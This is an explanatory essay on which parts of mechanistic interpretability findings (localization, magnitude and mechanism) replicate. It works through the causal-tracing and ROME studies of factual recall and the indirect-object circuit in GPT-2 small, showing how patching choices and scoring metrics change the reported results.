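# Which Parts of an Interpretability Claim Should Be Expected to Replicate

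## What an interpretability claim says and what it means to repeat it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, and no programmer writes the procedure they carry out. Researchers try to recover parts of that procedure. Typically, they identify a component of a language model, measure how much the output changes when they interfere with it, and explain what the component computes. A second team that repeats the work may find the same component but measure a different change in the output, or may reproduce both findings and still have good reason to doubt the explanation.

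### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the running vectors as a residual stream, a shared channel that every component reads from and adds to. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer does this:

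h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each moving information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time, expanding the vector into a larger space, applying a nonlinear function and compressing it again. Much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in the MLPs. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next, and converts these scores into probabilities. Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

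Since every component adds to the same stream, a researcher can ask how much each one contributed to the answer. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most because contributions roughly add up in logits but not in probabilities. An extra 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Two teams can therefore find that a component contributes the same number of logits and still report very different changes in probability.

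### The methods

Activation patching replaces an internal value, or activation, from one run of a model with the value from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single MLP, with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP carries information about the landmark. Repeating the swap layer by layer maps where the model carries this information, but the map covers only what differs between the two prompts. If the saved activations came from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate where the model represents the language of the text.

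The direction of the swap also matters, because two careful teams that patch in opposite directions can get different lists of important components for the same model. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B supply the right input. Putting the right value of A into a run on the wrong prompt (denoising) restores nothing, because B is still wrong. Putting a wrong value of A into a run on the right prompt (noising) breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two inputs, denoising A restores the behaviour and noising A does not break it.

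Ablation removes a component's contribution, commonly in one of three ways. On the John and Mary prompt, zero ablation sets a head's output to zeros. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over many sentences, which keeps whatever the head adds regardless of the sentence. Resample ablation, the noising form of patching, uses the head's output on another input, such as a sentence about Alice and Bob. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled. They generally prefer swapping outputs between prompts to either method, partly because swaps tend to leave the model in a more normal state.

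Researchers often use these tools to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they believe performs a task. To test the circuit, they ablate everything else and measure its faithfulness, the fraction of the behaviour that remains.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the input or output. For example, a probe might learn to predict from one layer's activations whether the model is about to refuse a request. Using refusal as their example, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the layer, but not whether the model computes refusal there or uses the information at all. Steering goes further by adding a direction to the activations. A suitable direction makes the model start refusing requests, which is evidence of a causal effect.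 Joshi and colleagues still distinguish a direction that controls refusal from the variable the model itself uses, since the direction may mix several concepts or work through a route that the model does not normally take.

Single neurons are hard to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates an activation h as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the features and z lists their strengths, nearly all of them zero. In its standard form, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of z. Ideally, one feature responds to "bank" in the financial sense and another to the bank of a river. A transcoder instead imitates a computation, using sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so that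 a researcher might read off which features at the word "Colosseum" lead to features for Rome. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with transcoders that span several layers, and the top prediction then matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. An explanation that comes from a transcoder therefore describes the transcoder directly and may not hold for the original model.

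### Three claims in one sentence

An invented finding about the John and Mary prompt, "Head 9.6 copies the name and accounts for 60% of the answer," contains a localization claim (head 9.6), a mechanism claim (it copies the name) and a magnitude claim (60% of the answer).

| Claim | Content | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Head 9.6 matters for giving the right name, and most other heads do not | Ablating head 9.6 changes nothing, or twenty other heads matter as much |
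| Magnitude | Ablating head 9.6 cuts the logit difference by 60%, say from 3.5 to 1.4 | The same ablation on the same prompts cuts it by 25% |
| Mechanism | The head finds the name that should come next and raises its logit | The head raises the logit of whichever name comes second in the sentence, right or wrong |

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides an explanation into where an algorithm sits in the network and what the algorithm is. The size of the effect needs its own row because it depends on choices that may not appear in the other two claims. The invented sentence omits the type of ablation, the prompts and the metric, and changing any of them can change the 60%.

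Ablation can identify the right head but underestimate its effect. When researchers ablate a head that copies the name, backup heads that normally contribute little begin to do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these heads make up for about 70% of the loss. A head that normally adds 2 logits would then seem to add only 0.6. The head still stands out, so the localization claim survives even though the measured effect is too small.

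Numbers also change for more mundane reasons. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that repeated a circuit study of how a model predicts acronyms. The circuits overlapped, but the circuit's score, a correlation between logits, was 0.72 rather than the 0.66 in the original report, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs. Whether a gap of 0.06 is a failure depends on the tolerance, the largest difference that the researchers agree in advance to accept.

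A claim can give the right location and the right number but the wrong mechanism, and this error is harder to detect. Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different subnetworks reproduced the function without error. Within a single subnetwork, the team could assign logic gates to the neurons in several incompatible ways, each consistent with the activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found neurons that matched each one perfectly, in that changing a variable in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. So a perfect score did not single out one explanation. It is uncertain how far this carries over to large language models, because nobody can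 enumerate the alternative explanations there. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or allows control of it. The reply is reasonable for many purposes, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the network works in the way the paper describes, which most papers appear to make.

Researchers studying the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, found heads that pushed the model away from the right name, which they called negative heads. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. They found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more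 likely. When they deleted everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect remained. The earlier measurements were sound, but a reader who concluded from them that the head's job was to oppose correct answers would have had the right head and the right sign of the effect but the wrong mechanism, and could not have discovered the mistake by repeating the name experiment.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, put the general point as "validation is not identification". They audited ten papers of their choosing and found that eight wholly or partly substituted a score such as faithfulness for the assumptions that a causal claim needs. Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allows, though they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings. These counts don't show that the mechanisms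 are wrong, but they suggest that a mechanism claim often has weaker support than its reported score implies.

### Rerun, reimplementation, extension

Papers define the terms for repeating a study differently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) calls a result replicable if a different team obtains it with different code, different data or both. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reserves "replicable" for new data with the same tools, and uses "robust" for the same data with rewritten code. The terms "rerun", "reimplementation" and "extension" are plainer and avoid this conflict. A rerun uses the original code on the same model and data. A reimplementation uses new code written from the experiment's description. An extension applies the experiment to a new model, dataset or training seed (the number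 that fixes the random choices in training).

A rerun can expose missing files, unrecorded random choices, software that no longer works and figures that the code does not produce. But a rerun repeats every mistake in the design. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out that using the same code and data makes the same result more likely, but that the result may still be wrong. For example, if the code that produced the 60% result patched the wrong token, rerunning it will produce 60% again.

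A reimplementation has a good chance of catching that mistake. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers and deliberately avoided the original code, so that differences between the code and the paper would not bias the attempts. Rewriting an experiment also exposes choices that the description leaves open. A second team that reads "we ablated head 9.6" has to decide whether to replace the head's output with zeros or with its mean. If it chooses the mean and gets 45%, it has learned that the number depends on a choice the first team did not report. The drawback is that when the results disagree, the error may be in the new code, and finding out usually requires comparing the two programs.

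Neither kind of repeat provides much evidence for a mechanism claim unless someone adds a new test. If two explanations predict the same result in the original experiment, they also predict it in a faithful copy. Testing head 10.7 on different text distinguished between the two interpretations of it.

An extension can supply that variety and reveal that a result depended on a peculiar set of prompts or on one training run. It also forces a restatement of the localization claim. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so we have no reason to expect head 9.6 to have the same function in a second model, even one with identical architecture and training data. A function, an approximate depth, the stage of training at which the function appears, a relation to other components,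 or a region in the space of weights might carry over instead. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. These heads emerged at about the same point in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably more. The claim that a previous-token head exists extends well across these models, but the claim that it is in layer 3 may not. Trott measured only attention patterns, so the evidence that the heads also function alike is weaker.

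### Why a failed extension may leave the original standing

Suppose a team looks for a name-copying head in a newer model and finds none. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, give three possible explanations for such a failure: the original was a false positive, the repeat was a false negative, or the repeat was done under conditions where the claim does not hold. Their example of the third is Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts, which indicated that nerves signal by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat it, including some of Loewi's own, failed because of the season. Loewi's original result was correct for the winter frogs he had used, but the hearts of summer frogs respond to the chemical in a way that makes the effect much harder to demonstrate.

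An interpretability result can depend on many conditions that change between studies. Patching evidence covers only the prompts in the experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, and a newer model may differ from the old one in size, data and architecture all at once. A finding can be correct for GPT-2 small and absent from every later model.

This defence is a problem because it is always available. Nosek and Errington describe research programmes that answer every failure by shrinking the claim until it covers almost nothing. They propose asking, before the results are in, whether a contrary outcome would lower confidence in the original claim. If so, the study is a replication. Otherwise, it tests how far the claim generalises. For the invented head, the answer depends on what its discoverers wrote. A failure in another model does not contradict "In GPT-2 small, head 9.6 copies the name",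 but it weakens the broader claim "Language models name the right person by means of a copying head". A team that published the broad version cannot fairly retreat to the narrow one after the extension has failed.

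## Where GPT models store facts: causal tracing repeated

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must get the answer from its weights, since the prompt does not contain it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that such facts come from the MLPs in the middle layers when they process the last token of the subject's name. They tested GPT-2 and a few similar models, but they stated their conclusion for autoregressive transformers in general, which generate text one token at a time. A failure to replicate in a newer family of models would therefore count against the claim as published.

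### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that damages the prompt with random noise instead of substituting another prompt. Meng and colleagues applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. Each prompt goes through the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the researchers save every activation. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%.
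2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The probability of the right answer dropped to about 8.5%.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. Later layers then compute as usual.

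The effect of an activation is the probability in the third run minus the probability in the second. This effect normally can't exceed the drop in probability caused by the noise, which averaged 18.6 percentage points.

Resetting the whole residual stream at layer 15, at the last subject token, recovered 8.7 of those points. The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for what seems to be the same measurement, which would make the effect 6.5 points instead. To separate the MLPs from attention, the team reset the outputs of each separately. Resetting a single MLP had a negligible effect, so they reset ten neighbouring layers at once. The MLP effect then peaked at 6.6 points, in a window centred on layer 17, while attention at the same token reached only 1.6. Attention mattered more in late layers at the final token of the prompt, as expected, since the model produces its answer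 there.

A further test supports the role of the MLPs. When the team reset an early state at the last subject token to its clean value but froze the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition, the early state lost its effect. Freezing attention in the same way caused no similar loss, so the clean information evidently had to pass through the MLPs to affect the output.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds memorised properties of that subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that the choice and order of the middle layers do not matter, so that any of them could store any fact.

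They tested this by changing facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table in which a key vector k for the subject retrieves a value vector v for its properties, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces the matrix with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

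Here C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which helps protect other facts, and Λ is a vector chosen so that W′k equals v* exactly. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

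The original researchers' checks already showed some variation. Traces of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar, but early attention at the last subject token was more prominent. The decisive token sometimes came earlier in the subject, as with "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

### Replacing the noise with another subject

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) reimplemented the experiment on GPT-2 XL and varied its settings. They built 145 pairs of prompts from the original datasets, with the same length but different answers within each pair, to compare adding noise to the subject with replacing it with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. In both cases, they restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token.

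Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as it had for Meng and colleagues. Swapping subjects produced a barely noticeable peak, whether measured by probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping because noise produces inputs unlike those in the model's training data, which may make its components behave abnormally. However, they do not call the noise results an illusion, and noise does not always produce the sharper peak. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, the peak from swapping the numbers was up to four times as sharp. The two procedures may also measure different things. Noise removes almost everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark, whereas swapping in the Colosseum removes only what distinguishes the two. If the middle MLPs supply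 a lot of general information about a subject, some of the difference between the peaks would reflect that information rather than abnormal behavior caused by noise.

The importance of the last subject token depends partly on the metric. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects at that token over all layers and divided the total by the total for the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 for probability but 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, the only case in which the middle tokens had the larger total.

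The ten-layer windows also contributed to the original peak. Restoring MLPs one at a time under noise, Zhang and Nanda found only a weak peak, at layer 15. When they restored windows of three, five and ten layers together, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, respectively. Neighbouring MLPs may do something together that none does alone, or a wide window may keep corrupted information out. In either case, the effect was measured for a block of layers, which gives little reason to single out layer 16 or 17.

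Later studies differ in method. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) examines models that send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. It scores recall by the logit of the true answer minus the logit of a false one. Other recent studies of factual recall still add noise to the input and score recall by probability.

### The same choices in the name task

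Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, for which earlier researchers had published a circuit of attention heads. They corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", and restored one head at a time. A head counted as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, the two corruptions detected these numbers of heads from the published circuit:

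| Type of head | Heads of this type | Detected with a swap | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, which copy the right name | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative name movers, which push against it | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate-token heads, which notice the repetition | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction heads, which continue earlier patterns | 2 | 1 | 1 |

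Every head in the table belongs to the published circuit, so neither corruption gave a wildly wrong result. But a researcher who used only one corruption would have drawn a different and quite incomplete circuit. Noise also gave head 0.10 a negative effect, although earlier work had found that it helps with the task.

There is some evidence that noise disturbs the heads themselves. On clean prompts, the name movers direct 0.58 of their attention to the right name on average. Noise split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), while a swap kept the usual pattern with the names exchanged. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which largely control the name movers, the logit difference recovered completely after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only to 0.49 after noise.

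Using probability as the metric also missed head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, which was detected using logit difference. After a swap, the model gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no head can lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which did not reach the −0.027 threshold for detecting a negative head.

Which tokens were corrupted mattered at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first "John" and "Mary" and left the second "John" alone, they found all three name movers but missed the S-inhibition heads with almost every combination of corruption method and metric. Two localization claims about the same task can therefore disagree because the experiments traced different information.

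### Editing where tracing finds little

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work better in layers where its tracing effect is large. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with GPT-J on 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and measured how much the edit raised that answer's probability.

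At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The standard methods edit layers 4 to 9, yet they successfully changed many facts whose largest tracing effects were in other layers.

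Edits succeeded almost completely at every tested layer but the last, with average scores above 96%, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also scored edits on paraphrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation and the tracing effect added just 2.4 percentage points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other editing methods and a version of tracing that zeroes activations instead of restoring them. Tracing was most closely related to editing success in an artificial task that resembled tracing, in which they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Even there, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

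Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so both results can be correct. Early-to-middle layers may have the largest tracing effects on average and also be the best place to edit most facts, even if the trace for a fact about the Space Needle doesn't help predict where to edit that fact. Hase and colleagues therefore accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. But their results refute the assumption that a trace identifies the best layer to edit, and seriously weaken the use of a successful edit as proof of where the model stored the fact.

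### Replies to the mismatch

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) later gave an explanation that fits this idea. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they showed that patching a direction in a model's activations can produce the expected change in output by activating a normally dormant pathway. They linked this effect to rank-one edits like those of ROME. An edit can then succeed at a layer that plays no part in recalling the original fact.

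Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer a different account, based on experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the subject's activations at one layer into all higher layers, so that the model could not process them further, and looked for the lowest layer at which the answer was still right. That layer averaged 4.61 in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 7.97 in Qwen, which has 36. They then looked for a set of layers that was sufficient for the answer, but would no longer be if any layer were removed. They gave layers outside the set activations from a prompt about a different subject. These sets averaged 5.91 layers in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and often skipped layers.

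For more than 80% of the facts in each model, the search also found a second set, which generally extended to deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works by interrupting a necessary step, whether or not the knowledge is stored there. Their results fit poorly with the conjecture that the choice and order of middle layers do not matter, because removing any member of a set broke recall. It is unclear whether the models normally use the second set or use it only when an experimenter blocks the first.

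These replies defend tracing by treating edits as weaker evidence. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) took that point further by studying truthfulness in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of attention heads, random sets often did as well as 16 heads chosen with probes. A standard steering method had worked much better on the chosen heads than on random ones, which had looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five allowed an edit about as effective as training the whole model to be truthful.

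This may not fully apply to facts. Meng and colleagues found that edits at tokens outside the subject generalised poorly or damaged other facts, so success did depend on token position. But the defence weakens the original paper's argument, which relied on editing to get from "these MLPs matter" to "these MLPs store the fact as a key and a value". If edits can succeed at layers that did not supply the fact, ROME's high scores are weak evidence that these MLPs store it that way.

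### Llama, Qwen and diffusion models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiments to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 known facts for each. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models further trained on DeepSeek's outputs. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token had a large effect, in line with the original claim. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model derived from it, the large effect came from restoring early attention instead.

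The team then repeated the freezing test. They restored a clean state, returned either the attention or the MLP outputs to their corrupted values in the layers where each type's effects were most concentrated, and measured how much of the recovered probability disappeared:

| Model | Loss after freezing MLPs | Loss after freezing attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84% | 8% |
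| DeepSeek model based on Qwen (1.5B) | 84% | about 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs as heavily as Llama does. Choe and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Qwen models store facts mainly in early attention. They argued that information can bypass a frozen attention layer, and they put more weight on a third test. In that test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token, then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention in Qwen substantially reduced that count.

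That conclusion seems too strong, because the third test cannot distinguish gathering a name from storing a fact. Hochman and colleagues summarise earlier research in which early attention first gathers a name of several tokens into its last token, and MLPs then add facts about the subject. If Qwen works like this, zeroing early attention would prevent the MLPs from receiving the full name, and restoring it would help even if the MLPs stored every fact. Meng and colleagues had suggested something similar about GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers and might therefore have to gather the name in just one or two.

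The results also do not divide cleanly by model family. In Choe and colleagues' larger set of Qwen models, both MLPs and attention contributed. GPT-2 Large had a marked early attention effect, Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the zeroing test, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) tested Qwen again. It compared Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. All four had an early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token. Qwen and Dream, which began its training from Qwen's weights, also had a secondary early attention effect. Both teams found that attention matters more in Qwen, but they disagree about whether it outweighs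 the MLPs.

The MLP site also appeared in the diffusion models, although they learn to predict text in a different way. But their peaks were weaker and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared only facts that both kinds of model recalled with similar confidence.

Both teams used noise and measured probability, so their tracing results don't show whether the peaks in Llama and Qwen would still appear if the subject were swapped for another. Park and Jo found the same region in two further analyses, one using gradients and one disabling MLPs, which reduces this worry somewhat. Hochman and colleagues used no noise and also found that the essential processing of the subject happens in fairly early layers. But they patched whole layers and all the subject's tokens, so their results support the approximate depth without testing the role of the MLPs or the last subject token.

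### Verdict on the three claims

The broad localization claim holds across models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Early-to-middle layers play an important part in recalling a fact while the model processes the subject, and MLPs contribute much of this effect. Readers should not expect the narrower claims to replicate. The exact peak layer varies between models, the sharpness of the peak depends on noise and wide windows, and early attention plays a larger role in Qwen than in the original account. Causal tracing is also a poor guide to which layer to edit for an individual fact.

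The claim about the effect's size does not transfer to other setups. The 6.6-point peak was measured in GPT-2 XL with strong noise, ten-layer windows and probability as the metric. Another team got a much lower peak in the same model by changing only the corruption, so a different number in a new model would be almost no evidence that the model recalls facts differently.

The mechanism claim is only partly supported. The freezing test is good evidence that information about the subject has to pass through MLPs, and Choe and colleagues got the same result in every family they tried. The stronger claim, that a middle-layer MLP stores a fact as an entry one could look up and replace, rested heavily on editing having worked. ROME still changes facts, but this no longer shows that the model stored the original fact in the layer ROME edits.

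## Two circuits in GPT-2 small: naming the indirect object and comparing years

A model can complete the John and Mary prompt using only the names in it, without the stored knowledge it needs to say where the Space Needle is, so the whole computation is easier to trace. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it in GPT-2 small. They attributed the task, which they called indirect object identification (IOI), to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A year later, another team described a circuit in the same model for comparing years. Each paper gave a list of components, a score near 90% and an account of how the components work together. Later researchers have tested all three, mostly for the name circuit.

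### The name circuit

The proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven classes:

| Class | Proposed job |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first and record where it was |
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
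| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the prompt, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the regular name movers stop working |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends along one chosen route. For example, they replaced what head 9.6 sends directly to the logits with what it would send for a sentence about three unrelated people, while every other head kept its usual input. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused the largest drops in the logit difference, so they called these the name movers. The next round looked for heads that influence where the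 name movers attend, and later rounds continued this search back to the start of the sentence.

Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so Wang and colleagues tested the heads' proposed functions separately. To test whether the name movers copy names, they computed what each would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the duplicate-token and induction heads mainly pass on where "John" first appeared rather than the name itself. Altering the position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

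If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", as the algorithm implies, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the rate at which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%. This is better evidence for the mechanism than another high score on the original prompts, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of adding the sentence without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which Wang and colleagues' account did not cover.

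### Where the 87% came from

Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56. To measure the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on "ABC" sentences, which use the same templates but three different names. Heads inside the circuit kept their normal output only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the full model's value.

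The procedure helps the circuit a lot, because the averages still carry the information that a name should come next and the MLPs stay in place. The model can't do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer knocked out. So the 87% measures what 26 heads can do with the MLPs intact and the sentence's grammar already worked out.

A circuit with a higher score does not necessarily explain the model better. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But it missed much of how the model responds when heads are removed. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the model's logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the 26-head circuit and the full model respond alike when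 both lose the same heads. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09 logits, nearly the whole effect.

### Changing the measurement

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the way of scoring it:

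| Choice | Original setting | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads (nodes) | Connections between heads (edges) | Much higher score |
| Replacement value | Average over ABC prompts | Value from one ABC prompt | Lower score |
| Token positions | Those the circuit specifies | Every position | Lower score |
| Prompts behind each average | About seven per template | More | Higher score |
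| Calculation | Ratio of the averages | Average of the ratios | Much higher score |

The choice between nodes and edges matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. An intact head can still send information along connections that the circuit diagram leaves out, such as from a previous-token head directly to a name mover. When Miller and colleagues kept only the diagram's connections at the specified positions and replaced the rest with average activations, the median score was well over 100%. The average score was close to 150%, which would mean that "Mary" leads by over 5 logits in the isolated circuit instead of 3.56. This test matches the published hypothesis most closely, and it suggests that the diagram omits connections that normally reduce that lead.

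The circuit also scored higher on prompts that begin "John and Mary" and continue with "John" (the BABA order) than on those that begin "Mary and John" (ABBA). The original experiment mixed the two orders, so its score depends partly on the proportion of each.

The number of prompts used for each average is harder to defend. The score rises steadily with that number, and about four prompts are enough to reproduce the 87%. The small sample was probably an accident, because the public version of the code divides the requested number of prompts among the 15 templates, so a request for 100 leaves about seven for each. Averages over so few names are noisy and may push the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas averages over a larger sample mostly remove the information. A careful reimplementation with more prompts will therefore probably miss 87%.

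The last row of the table is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose there are only two prompts, with these invented logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 200% |
| Average | 3.2 | 2.8 | 140% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.8 ÷ 3.2 = 87.5%, while the average of the ratios is 140%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages, which gives more weight to prompts on which the model strongly prefers one name. The average of the ratios counts every prompt equally and becomes unstable when the model has almost no preference. If the model's logit difference on prompt 2 were 0.004, that prompt would score 20,000%, but the ratio of the averages would rise only to 93%.

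Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The ratio of averages is more stable, but in it, prompts on which the circuit does too well cancel out those on which it does badly. The 87% figure therefore does not mean that the circuit reproduces 87% of the behavior on a typical prompt.

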